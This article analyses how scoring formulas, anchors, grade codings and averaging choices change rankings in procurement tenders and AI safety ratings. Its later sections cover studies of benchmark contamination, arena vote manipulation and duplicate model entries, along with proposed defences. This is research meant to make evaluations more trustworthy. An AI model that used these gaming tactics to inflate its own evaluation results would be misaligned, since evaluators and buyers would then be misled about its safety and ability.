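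Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis ranks the options under thousands of randomly drawn sets of weights, rather than a single chosen set, and reports how often each option takes each place. It can also report the average of the weights that put an option first. Readers can use this average to see roughly what they would have to value to agree with that choice. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, Q wins 67% of the time and P 33%. The average winning weight on explainability is 0.67 for Q and 0.17 for P.

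Campello and colleagues applied this method to the Global AI Index. They built a new ranking by checking which country in each pair was ahead in more of the random draws. With completely random weights, the United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places, but the United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th. When the weights had to follow Tortoise's order of importance, the United Kingdom returned to 4th and Canada fell from 5th to 7th. The United Kingdom's place therefore depends on the order of importance, while the top three seem not to depend on the weights, at least if readers accept the seven criteria and the data.

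They also report that their new rankings are more robust than Tortoise's, because the new ones are closer on average to the rankings produced by random weights. This is weak evidence for the new rankings, since they summarise those same random draws.

Campello and colleagues acknowledge that completely random weights ignore the criteria's relative importance and experts' opinions. They suggest fixing the order of importance and leaving the exact weights open. For P and Q, this reverses the result. If robustness must weigh at least as much as explainability, w lies between 0 and 0.5, and P wins 67% of the time. Someone who wants a particular winner can therefore argue about which weights are plausible instead of arguing for exact weights.

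The method also does not prevent splitting. Q wins when explainability's weight exceeds one third. If the buyer divides robustness into three sub-criteria, each with the same scores as robustness, and treats every combination of the four weights as equally likely, Q's share of wins falls from 67% to (2/3)³, or about 30%.

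## How the scoring scale changes the result

The break-even weight depends on the robustness scores, which depend partly on the anchors the buyer chose. At equal weights, Q beats P by 75 to 70 when an attack success rate of 20% scores zero. If 8% scores zero instead, P's rate of 4% scores 50 and Q's rate of 6% scores 25, so P wins by 55 to 52.5. Q then needs an explainability weight above five ninths to win, up from one third.

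At equal weights, P wins if the rate that earns zero is between 5% and 10%, and Q wins if it is outside that range. Above 10%, the gap of 2 percentage points is worth fewer points than Q's 20-point lead on explainability. Below 5%, Q's robustness score is already zero, so a stricter scale only lowers P's. A very strict robustness scale can therefore help Q, the system that is easier to attack. If 4% earns zero, for example, neither system gets any points for robustness and Q wins by 40 to 30.

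### How to justify the anchors

Absolute scoring prevents rank reversal, but the buyer still has to decide where to put the anchors. The Government Analysis Function's guide starts from a criterion's range of interest, and the buyer can set the limits of that range without looking at the options. The buyer can then exclude any system outside the limits, so the anchors also serve as thresholds. The guide also warns against narrowing the range unnecessarily.

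A buyer who would reject any system above 8% has a reason to put the lower anchor there. But the swing in robustness is then only two fifths as large, so its weight relative to explainability should fall in proportion. The weights become 2/7 for robustness and 5/7 for explainability, and Q wins again, by 64.3 to 57.1. If the weights followed the anchors exactly, the choice of anchors wouldn't matter within the range. It matters in practice because people adjust their weights too little and many buyers copy the weights from an earlier tender. A familiar level, such as their current system's rate, is therefore a good anchor.

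The anchor can also come from a system outside the competition. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark that divides a system's share of violating answers by that of a reference. The reference uses the worse score of the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, at 0.1% violating answers.

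This shows that the standard is achievable, but the standard changes as the reference systems improve. If a buyer graded P and Q this way with a reference rate of 5%, both would be Good. At 4%, P would still be Good but Q would be Fair.

### Grades and the distances between them

Panels often give grades because they have no rate to convert. Suppose a panel rates system J excellent for honesty and poor for explainability, and system K good and fair. Both criteria have equal weights. The buyer still has to turn the four grades into numbers:

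| Poor, fair, good, excellent | J (excellent, poor) | K (good, fair) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Tie |
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | J |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | K |

All three codings preserve the order of the grades, but so do infinitely many others, as *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out about such codings in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses another, the US grade-point system, to turn letter grades into numbers.

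The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of the problem in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, one can make any change that keeps the order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one can only multiply every number by the same positive amount and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so equal differences stay equal.

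Later theorists asked whether a claim is meaningful, rather than whether a statistic is allowed. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) adopts their definition, under which a statement is meaningful if no permissible change of the numbers alters whether it is true. "Monday's average temperature was higher than Tuesday's" is meaningful because it is true in Celsius if and only if it is true in Fahrenheit, but "J's average grade is higher than K's" is not meaningful, as the table shows.

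Some comparisons of averages come out the same under any coding that gives better grades higher numbers. If J were excellent on honesty and fair on explainability, and K were fair on honesty and good on explainability, J would always have the higher average, because its better grade beats K's better grade and their lower grades are equal. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. It is weaker than dominance between systems, since K is ahead on explainability. It also relies on weighting both criteria equally and coding them the same way, which assumes that a step from good to excellent is worth as much for honesty as for explainability.

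Some people reject Stevens's restrictions. On what Hand calls the operational view, a score means whatever the scoring procedure defines it to mean, and people can average it as they like. This view suits tenders better than laboratory work, because a buyer who announces that "excellent" earns 5 points and "good" earns 3 is stating what it will reward, and that statement can't be false. The buyer should still have a reason for making the steps between ratings equal or unequal, just as it should for its weights, rather than copying a 1-to-4 scale from a template.

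### Ceilings, bunching and rounding

A scale has a ceiling if every system beyond a certain level gets full marks. If the buyer gave 100 points for any attack success rate up to 6%, P and Q would both get 100, and Q would win 90 to 80 overall. That is reasonable only if the buyer has no use for a rate below 6%.

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), a preliminary rating of 17 models, includes a criterion on which the top five all score 100, so it can't affect their order. Rounding and letter grades also change how large the gaps between models look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A with 81 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 gets a B with 79. These totals match the rounded averages of three scores, which puts the unrounded gap at about 1.7 points. GPT-5.4 Mini is another 5.3 points behind Opus but also gets a B.

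Grades can hide much larger differences. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which uses AILuminate's grades, Very Good covers 0.1% to 7.7% violating answers, Good up to 23.1%, Fair up to 46.3% and Poor up to 100%. Rates of 4% and 6% would both be Very Good, so a buyer who scored only the grade would see no difference between P and Q. Near a boundary, however, a tiny difference can change the grade. The judge's errors add to the problem, and *AILuminate* acknowledges that one system's margin of error can span several grades.

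Panels also tend to bunch their scores, often because they are reluctant to use the ends of the scale. Suppose a cautious panel scores P at 66 and Q at 74 for explainability, instead of 60 and 80. Q still leads, but by 8 points instead of 20, so explainability has less influence on the result even though its weight hasn't changed. With the 20% anchor and equal weights, P now wins by 73 to 72.

The UK government warns that bids may bunch together if there are only a few scoring bands. It suggests an even number of bands, which leaves no middle one to choose, and less regular steps, such as 20, 40, 73.3, 89.9 and 100 instead of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Irregular steps still give two bids in the same band the same score, but they can change how bids in different bands compare. For example, a system in the top band on one criterion and the bottom band on another averages 60 on either scale. A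 system in the middle band on both criteria ties with it at 60 under regular steps, but clearly beats it with 73.3 under irregular ones.

A harder test may separate systems that all score near the top of an easier one. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were graded Good or Very Good on AILuminate in ordinary use, but all the models tested did worse under attack. Of the 39 systems in the MLCommons results, four kept their grade under attack, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two.

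### A tender weighted 75% to quality

When scores are close together on one criterion, a criterion with widely spread scores decides the result. BTO (2016), a Scottish law firm, describes a tender with three bidders in which quality counted for 75% and price for 25%. Bidder C bid £65 per unit, below the maximum of £75, and Bidder B bid £0. The buyer scored prices relative to the lowest one, so B got all 25 points for price and the other two got none. B had the lowest quality score but beat the others by 16.46 and 23.13 points.

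BTO calculates that C would have needed 72.08 of the 75 quality points to have had a chance. Together with the margins, this implies roughly the following scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 75 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 55.6 |
| Price, out of 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 49.0 | 72.1 | 55.6 |

The quality scores were within 8.5 points of each other, while the price scores spanned their full range of 25 points. Price therefore had about three times as much effect on the result as quality, despite having a third of the weight.

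BTO calls the result absurd. The formula was certainly absurd, because C would still have scored zero for price if it had asked for one penny. But a better formula might not have changed the winner. On an absolute scale from £75 to £0, C's price would have earned 3.3 points and B would still have won, by 72.1 to 59.0. C would have won only if the buyer had given full marks to every price below about £60. A free offer is an advantage if the supplier can deliver, and a buyer who doubts that should investigate the offer. Under the procurement rules of the time, the UK government told buyers to ask for an explanation of any abnormally low bid and to include low prices in their dummy bids. This buyer admitted that it hadn't expected a bid of zero.

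BTO also reports that French judges rejected a relative formula that gave the more expensive of two bids a score of zero, no matter how close the prices were. Absolute scoring avoids this but doesn't guarantee a wide spread of scores on the criteria the buyer cares about.

### Straight and curved formulas

With anchors at 0% and 20%, a straight formula gives 5 points for each percentage-point drop in the attack success rate, whether from 20% to 19% or from 1% to 0%. A curved formula gives more points for some drops than for others. The common price formula, which divides the lowest rate by each system's own, is steep near the best system and flatter further away. If the lowest rate is 2%, a rise from 2% to 4% lowers the score by 50 points, but a rise from 4% to 6% lowers it by only 16.7. BTO calls this unevenness, because it penalises the bids closest to the best one most heavily.

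The choice of unit can change which system looks safer. Hand gives the examples of speed and duration, and of fuel use in gallons per mile or miles per gallon. The two measures in each pair rank individual cases the same way but can rank averages in opposite ways. Attack results have the same property. Suppose one system fails on 2% of goals under one kind of attack and 10% under another, while a rival fails on 5% under both. The first system's average failure rate is 6%, so the rival looks safer. But if testers report the number of goals attempted per successful attack, the first system looks safer, because it scores 50 and 10, for an average of 30, while the rival averages 20.

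The buyer can choose a scale by deciding what it wants to reduce. If it expects equal numbers of both attacks, and every success does the same harm, the average success rate is the right measure because it is proportional to the total harm. Hand makes the same point by citing a statistician who warned against comparing diets by the logarithm of calves' weights, because farmers aren't paid by the logarithm. A curved scale is justified when harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of successes, for instance if the first publicised failure does most of the damage to a company's reputation.

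### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The weighted sum is an arithmetic average. Multiplying the scores, as Barzilai and Golany propose, gives a geometric average, in which the weights become powers:

V = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × vₙ^wₙ

The two averages treat one very low safety score quite differently. With equal weights:

| | System L | System M |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 95 | 60 |
| Explainability | 95 | 60 |
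| Robustness | 5 | 60 |
| Arithmetic average | 65 | 60 |
| Geometric average | 35.6 | 60 |

L wins on the arithmetic average even though it scores almost no points for robustness. It loses badly on the geometric average, which would be zero if its robustness score were zero, whatever its other scores.

A safety buyer may want the geometric average to penalize low scores heavily, but this makes it extremely sensitive to small changes at the bottom of the scale. If L's robustness score fell from 5 to 1, its arithmetic average would drop by 1.3 points and its geometric average by 14.8. With the 20% anchor, that four-point fall corresponds to a difference of 0.8 percentage points in the attack success rate, which judge error could easily produce.

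The lower anchor also affects the result more with a geometric average. If 20% earns zero, Q scores higher, 74.8 to 69.3. If 8% earns zero, P leads 54.8 to 44.7, a margin of 10.1 points compared with 2.5 on the arithmetic average. If 6% earns zero, Q's overall score is zero.

A threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate of 15%, is easier to explain than a geometric average. If the limit is set on the rate rather than the score, it stays the same when someone later moves the scale's anchors. The drawback is that a system at 14.9% passes and one at 15.1% fails, while a geometric average penalises weak systems gradually. Both methods still require evaluators to decide what level of performance is unacceptable.

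### Does unequal spacing matter in practice?

Many practitioners would reply that they have always averaged ratings and that it rarely does much harm. Stevens allowed this "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to useful results, though he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, went further and criticised using his scale types to decide which statistics are allowed. Hand agrees that researchers should be free to explore their data, but says a pattern found under only one arbitrary coding is unlikely to be of interest. A buyer can't treat a tender as exploration, because it has to produce a winner.

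Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the practitioners' reply on surveys. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the numbers on a line so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. They measured how unequal the gaps were by dividing the gaps' standard deviation by its largest possible value, which gives 0 for equal gaps and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, so most people used the scale almost evenly.

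Recalculating the results of 73 published papers on wellbeing showed that about 25% of the estimated effects could change sign under a plausible recoding, and about 60% could if any coding that kept the order was allowed. Trade-offs were much more sensitive to recoding. For example, the amount of income that makes up for unemployment varied substantially even under modest recodings. This is a problem for a weighted sum, which depends on trade-offs between criteria.

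Buyers also have fewer ratings to average. A panel's consensus grade for explainability, for example, is a single rating. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), on research into how people use computers, reports broad agreement that single ratings should not be treated as interval data, but more dispute over treating averages of several related questions that way.

A buyer can test how much the spacing between grades matters in its own case. With four grades, Hand suggests fixing the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1, then moving the middle two through every position that keeps the order. Kaiser and Lepinteur look for the least uneven coding that overturns the result. Suppose honesty has a weight of 0.6 in the comparison of J and K. With equal steps, J wins 60 to 53.3. Relative to K, J gains 0.6 times the step from good to excellent and loses 0.4 times the step from poor to fair,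 so K overtakes it when the lower step is more than 1.5 times the upper one. The least uneven coding that produces a tie is about 0, 39, 74 and 100, instead of 0, 33, 67 and 100. J's win is fragile because this coding scores only 0.11 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of unevenness, less than the average they found.

If honesty has a weight of 0.75, a tie requires coding the four grades as about 0, 46, 85 and 100, which scores 0.28. This makes J's win considerably safer. The comparison with 0.17 is rough, because a panel grading AI systems may not space its grades the way the public spaces life satisfaction ratings. Before the bids arrive, the buyer could have its panel do the same exercise by placing the four grades on a line according to how much each step is worth.

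## Re-analyses of real tenders and AI leaderboards

Researchers have recalculated rankings using bids from real tenders and data from AI leaderboards, changing one thing at a time to see how often a losing rival or a different formula changes the winner.

### Two price formulas

Schotanus and colleagues collected 303 Dutch public tenders, each worth at least €134,000. A single government buying office supplied 252 of them. To see what happens when a losing bid enters, they used the 211 tenders in which the buyer had scored price relatively with one formula. In 162 of these, the buyer used the common curved formula:

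price points = maximum points × lowest price / bidder's price

In the other 49, the buyer used a straight formula:

price points = maximum points × (2 − bidder's price / lowest price)

Both formulas give the cheapest bid full marks. A bid at 1.5 times the lowest price gets two thirds of the points under the curved formula and half under the straight one.

A new lowest price has opposite effects under the two formulas. Suppose price is worth up to 40 points, bid A costs €100,000 and bid B costs €120,000. A third bidder then offers €80,000:

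| | A's price points | B's price points | A's lead on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight formula, two bids | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Straight formula, third bid at €80,000 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Curved formula, two bids | 40 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Curved formula, third bid at €80,000 | 32 | 26.7 | 5.3 |

Under the curved formula, A's lead shrinks, as P's did when R entered. If B is 6 points ahead on quality, A wins by 0.7 points before the third bid and loses by 0.7 after it. Under the straight formula, A's lead grows. If B is 9 points ahead on quality, B wins by 1 point before the third bid and loses by 1 after it. In both cases, the third bid can come last if its quality is poor enough.

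### Adding a losing bid

For each of the 211 tenders, Schotanus and colleagues calculated the price at which an invented extra bid would lose but still change the winner. Such a bid was possible in 28 tenders, or 14.2% of those with the curved formula and 10.2% of those with the straight one. In another 75, the winner had both the lowest price and the best quality, so no losing bid could have displaced it. Without these 75, the share of vulnerable tenders rises to about 21%.

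These percentages overstate how often reversals really happen, because a supplier would have to bid far below everyone else and still be bad enough to lose, which is unusual. The invented bids were on average 42% cheaper than the lowest real price, whereas in 60% of the tenders the two lowest real prices were within 20% of each other.

An invented bid could change the winner in 17.5% of tenders with four or more real bids, compared with 10.5% of those with two or three. The rate also varied with the weight on price, from 4.4% when price counted for less than 20% of the total to about 20% when it counted for between 20% and 60%. It was zero when price counted for more than 60%, but there were only 15 such tenders, which is too few to conclude much.

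Tenders without a minimum quality score were also more vulnerable, with a rate of 19.0%, compared with 8.1% for tenders with one. A threshold excludes many of the cheap, poor bids that cause reversals. But buyers decided whether to set one, and the two groups of tenders differed in other ways. For example, three quarters of the tenders for financial, property and leasing services had a threshold, and these also tended to put a low weight on price. Some of the gap may therefore come from the weights.

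### Removing the cheapest bid

Schotanus and colleagues also removed the cheapest bid from each tender and recalculated the result. This test needs no invented prices, and its reversal rate was much lower, at about 2.4%.

The real tenders were too few to show how this rate varies, so the study simulated 10,000 tenders at a time. It drew the quality scores and the number of bids from distributions fitted to the Dutch data. No standard distribution fitted the real prices, so the simulation used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average price. The rate peaked at nearly 4% when the weight on price was between 50% and 70%. A quality threshold lowered this peak by about 1.3 percentage points. Because nothing else changed in the simulation, this is cleaner evidence for thresholds than the comparison of real tenders.

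With the curved formula, the reversal rate rose from 2.1% for three bids to 4.8% for eight, because a larger field is more likely to include one unusually cheap bid. The spread of prices had a stronger effect. When Schotanus and colleagues cut the standard deviation of prices to 5%, reversals almost disappeared, and when they raised it to 30%, the reversal rate more than doubled.

### A second set of tenders

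In *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017) ran a similar test on 315 tenders from a Dutch procurement company's database, each with at least three bids. They recalculated each result with 22 relative formulas, including the common curved one, and then removed one bid at a time.

When they removed the winner, the curved formula put someone other than the runner-up in first place in 1.9% of tenders. Removing a losing bid changed the winner in only 0.07% of cases. This rate is presumably a share of the roughly 1,500 losing bids they removed, since even one of the 315 tenders would be 0.3%. It was below 0.5% for 16 of the 22 formulas, but reached 5.4% for one.

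Schotanus and colleagues say their result is in line with this earlier work, but the range they cite from it, 1.27% to 6.35%, comes from removing winning bids. The rates for removing losing bids, which is closer to their own definition of rank reversal, are mostly much lower. Reversals after a withdrawal are therefore uncommon in both datasets, but the rates differ.

Stilger and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is very low, since buyers rarely disqualify a bid after announcing the ranking. Schotanus and colleagues reply that if a supplier with no chance of winning can decide the result by choosing whether to bid, the winner owes its contract partly to luck, whether or not any bid is later withdrawn. Their view seems better suited to a buyer choosing a formula, who doesn't yet know which suppliers will bid. But the 14.2% is still not a forecast, because the true rate depends on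 how often very cheap, poor bids arrive, which neither study measures.

The two studies also can't detect intent. Stilger and colleagues point out that a supplier could ask a friendly firm to submit a bid designed to lose. The data contain prices and scores, so a planted bid would look the same as an honest bad one.

The choice of formula affected far more tenders than the removal of a bid. Stilger and colleagues applied 27 formulas to all 382 tenders in their database and found that two formulas gave the same winner in 62% to 100% of tenders, depending on the pair. In one tender, a bid of €352,250 had a quality score of 40% and a bid of €1,301,500 had 70%. The cheaper bid won once the weight on price exceeded 10% under some formulas and 37% under others, so at a weight of 25% the winner would have depended on the formula.

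Schotanus and colleagues mention a weakness in these comparisons. Suppliers had prepared their bids for the buyer's actual formula and might have offered different prices under another one.

### From prices to attack success rates

All of these formulas scored price, which has a unit and nobody disputes once the bids are open. The buyers' panels had already scored quality, and the researchers took those scores as given. The results can't show how often panels misjudge quality, or what would happen if a buyer also scored quality relative to the other bids.

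The simulations suggest that reversals may be more common when a buyer applies a price formula to an attack success rate. Reversals became more frequent as prices spread out, and attack success rates can vary much more than prices do. The rates of systems P, Q and R (4%, 6% and 2%) have a standard deviation of 50% of their average, well above the highest spread in the simulations. A losing bid is rarely 42% below the lowest of the other prices, but an attack success rate 42% below P's 4% would be 2.3%, which is quite ordinary. A losing rival with that rate would put Q ahead of P. This is an extrapolation, but the reason for doubting the 14.2% figure in tenders is weaker for safety scores.

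Another of Stilger and colleagues' tests applies more directly to AI comparisons. They gave quality a weight of 80% and multiplied each winning bid's price by 50. Under the common curved formula, 10.5% of those bids still won. Raising the price could lose a bid at most the 20 points available for price, so a bidder far enough ahead on quality could charge any amount and still win. Similarly, if robustness has a weight of 0.2 and scores can't fall below zero, a system that leads by more than 20 points on the other attributes combined will win even if every attack on it succeeds.

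### Training on the test questions

Suppliers in a tender can't see the other bids in advance, but AI developers can often see the tests. They can raise a model's score by including the test questions in its training. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard, under four ways of combining the scores:

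- The plain average of a model's scores.
- The median of its scores.
- Pairwise majority, where the top model must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.
- The mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks.

They used results from two sets of tests, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. Each model took a turn as the one the developer wanted to promote. The table shows how many tasks the median model needed:

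| | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Win rates are harder to manipulate than average scores because the leader's win rate is often already close to the maximum. Suppose the leader averages 80 across 24 tasks and a developer's model scores 60 on each, a total gap of 20 × 24 = 480 points. If training on a task raises the model's score there to 100, each task gains 40 points, so 12 tasks close the gap. Now suppose the leader beats 95% of models on a typical task and the developer's model beats 50%. The total gap is 45 × 24 = 1,080 points and each task can gain at most 50, so the developer needs 22 tasks. A perfect score puts the developer's model 20 points above the leader's average,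 which helps make up for weak scores elsewhere, but a perfect win rate puts it only 5 points above the leader's typical win rate.

The median model is far from the top, however, and the developers with the most to gain are those whose models are already near it. The choice of formula matters less for them. Training on at most five MMLU subjects could bring 14% of the models (three of 22) to the top under the plain average and 5% (one of 22) under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were 1.0% and 0.5%, respectively.

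Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of tasks under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, since standard software found the exact answer for both leaderboards.

Mean win rates depend on which models are compared, so adding or removing one model can reverse the ranking of two others. A plain average avoids this rank reversal, but developers can inflate it more easily by training on a few tasks. HELM, a project that publishes model evaluations, originally used mean win rates because its tests used different metrics that couldn't sensibly be averaged. In 2025 it used average scores for a new leaderboard, partly because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison.

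Pairwise majority avoids the dependence on other models, and on both leaderboards one model beat each of the others on more tasks than it lost. On BIG-Bench Hard, though, the method was about as easy to manipulate as the average, and it can produce cycles on other data.

The calculation assumes that a developer can reach a perfect score on any task without losing points elsewhere. In practice, training on leaked questions may help only partly and may make the model worse at other things, so the true numbers are probably higher. The calculation also doesn't show whether any developer on these leaderboards has trained on leaked questions, which is hard to check because leading companies keep their training data private.

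For a safety rating, the number of tests is a more serious concern than the formula. Suppose a rater averages scores from three public safety tests, and the leader averages 80 while a rival scores 70 on each. The rival's developer could match the leader by raising its score on just one test to 100. A rating with few criteria is easy to read and weight, but it also means a developer can raise its rating by training on only a few tests.

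### The Bradley–Terry model

Some leaderboards have no fixed questions to train on. In an arena, a user types any prompt, sees the answers of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Most arenas turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that a user prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

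Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 0.32 in strength raises the stronger model's chance to 58%. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena, the best-known site, led the 20th-placed model by roughly that much in early 2026. A gap of nineteen places can therefore correspond to a difference that a user would hardly notice in a single comparison.

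The arena chooses the strengths that make the votes it received most probable. At these strengths, the formula predicts as many wins for each model as the model actually had. If every pair of models has met equally often, ranking by strength is therefore the same as ranking by total wins.

This connects the arena to the Borda count, an old voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. A candidate's total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters. The mean win rate gives the same order if tasks are the voters and there are no ties. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Leaderboard Hacking* that arenas should inherit the known weaknesses of the Borda count, including its sensitivity to candidates who have no chance of winning.

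### How far arena ranks can move

To test this, Fleisig and colleagues took a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They added votes or models to the data and measured how far each model could rise:

| Addition to the data | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 votes slanted to help one model | 20 places |
| Up to 10 copies of some other model | 15 places |
| Up to 10,000 votes on prompts that suit one model | 15 places |
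| Added copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

Some of the slanted votes were on pairs that didn't include the favoured model, because weakening its competitors also helped it. The chosen prompts were in languages that the favoured model handled relatively well. Each vote on these prompts could be sincere, and only the mix of prompts was unfair.

The largest rises were unusual. Adding copies usually moved a model by one to seven places, and combining copies with chosen prompts raised only nine models by more than ten. The models that moved most easily tended to be just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. Ten thousand votes is about a tenth of the dataset, although rises of two or three places took less than 2%. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the total,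 so a tenth would be about half a million votes there. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding or search, have about as many votes as the dataset.

The researchers ran everything on stored data and, for ethical reasons, didn't try to move a live ranking. Their results show what an unscrupulous supplier could achieve if nobody intervened, but contain no evidence that any supplier has tried.

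They also checked how much the models already in the data affected one another's ranks, which is more informative about ordinary use. Including or leaving out a real family of models, such as all the Claude models, moved some other models by one to four places. Part of this movement came from the change in the number of votes, because removing the same number of votes at random also moved some models. For the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families, the shift was larger than random removal could explain. Rank reversal therefore affects real arena rankings even without manipulation, but it moves models by a few places rather than fifteen.

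Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the individual votes that most affect a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, deleting five particular votes changed the top model. Removing one influential model and all the votes on it moved 28 others by up to ten places.

That five votes were enough mostly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Random changes of similar size barely affected the overall ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which one model must overtake another by more than the margin of error, and this took about 13 times as many changes on average. MT-Bench, a much smaller set of votes, was more robust. Its top model changed only after 92 of its 3,355 votes were deleted. They attribute this to its expert curation. MT-Bench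 also seems to compare only a handful of models, since one of them took part in 30% of the matches, and near-ties are less likely in a small field.

Arena votes measure which answer people prefer, so these figures don't apply directly to safety. But a rater could easily collect votes on which of two explanations is clearer, or which of two refusals is more appropriate, and rank systems with the same formula. The result on prompts applies more widely, because a supplier that contributes questions to a shared safety test could favour its own system by choosing languages or topics it handles well, even if every verdict is correct.

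### Entering the same model twice

A developer may also gain by entering several copies of its model. Each copy gets its own votes, so the copies' scores differ by chance, and the developer benefits from whichever does best. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If two developers have equally good models and enter one each, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one of them enters two copies, its chance rises to about two thirds.

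They prove that submitting copies of a model can help it even if all users judge by the same standard and the Bradley–Terry model describes their votes perfectly. Copies help most when the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially with one or a few copies. An earlier experiment had shown the effect on the live site, where researchers submitted identical copies of a model and one ranked several places above another.

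The effect depends entirely on chance, so it disappears as the number of votes grows. It can also arise innocently, because developers often release several nearly identical versions of a model, and a buyer who looks only at the highest-ranked one will tend to see the luckiest.

### Defences

Hays and colleagues propose a rule under which each developer must first rank its own models. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower of the two scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first one higher. If the first copy scores higher, it keeps its score, which is about what it would have earned alone. If the second scores higher, both get the first copy's score. The second copy therefore adds almost nothing to the developer's best result. Any remaining advantage shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so halving it takes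 four times as many votes.

This rule doesn't stop someone from adding copies of a third party's model. To address this, Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting submissions of similar models and giving less weight to wins by models near the bottom of the table. The weighting idea comes from a variant of the Borda count used in elections in Nauru, where first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. A partial version of this weighting cut the largest rise caused by added models from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average of each model's largest possible rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The full version did worse than the partial one on both measures, with a largest rise of 12 places and an average of 4.39.

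To counter slanted votes, they recommend verified accounts and checks for voters whose choices consistently help one model. To counter chosen prompts, an arena can group prompts, by language for example, and give each group a fixed weight, so that many extra prompts in one language would have little effect. But whoever runs the arena has to choose the groups and weights, and these are the same decisions a buyer makes when setting criteria.

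### The winner's curse

Even without manipulation, the top score on a leaderboard probably overstates the model's ability. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck with the questions, and the model that comes first is likely to have been luckier than most. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten models would each get 70% of all possible questions right, and each answers its own random sample of 500. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 73% on average. If all ten answer the same questions, their luck is partly shared and the effect is smaller.

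Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks, mostly tests of coding, customer service and instruction following. They drew thousands of random samples from each benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how much the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess down to the full number of tasks and subtracted it from the published score. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was more than 1 point on half the benchmarks.

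Xu and colleagues used the same samples to measure how secure each rank is, calculating for each model a range of ranks that covered at least 80% of the samples. Going down the table, they put models in the same tier as long as all their ranges had a rank in common. The top tier held more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

One of these benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Its leaderboard had 173 entries in a snapshot from February 2026. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. Either could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the leading tier held 13 entries. The record score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

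The size of a tier depends on how much certainty the reader wants. The leading tier grew from 13 entries to 24 when the ranges covered 95% of the samples instead of 80%. Two models in the same tier may still differ in quality, but the benchmark has too few tasks to separate them reliably.

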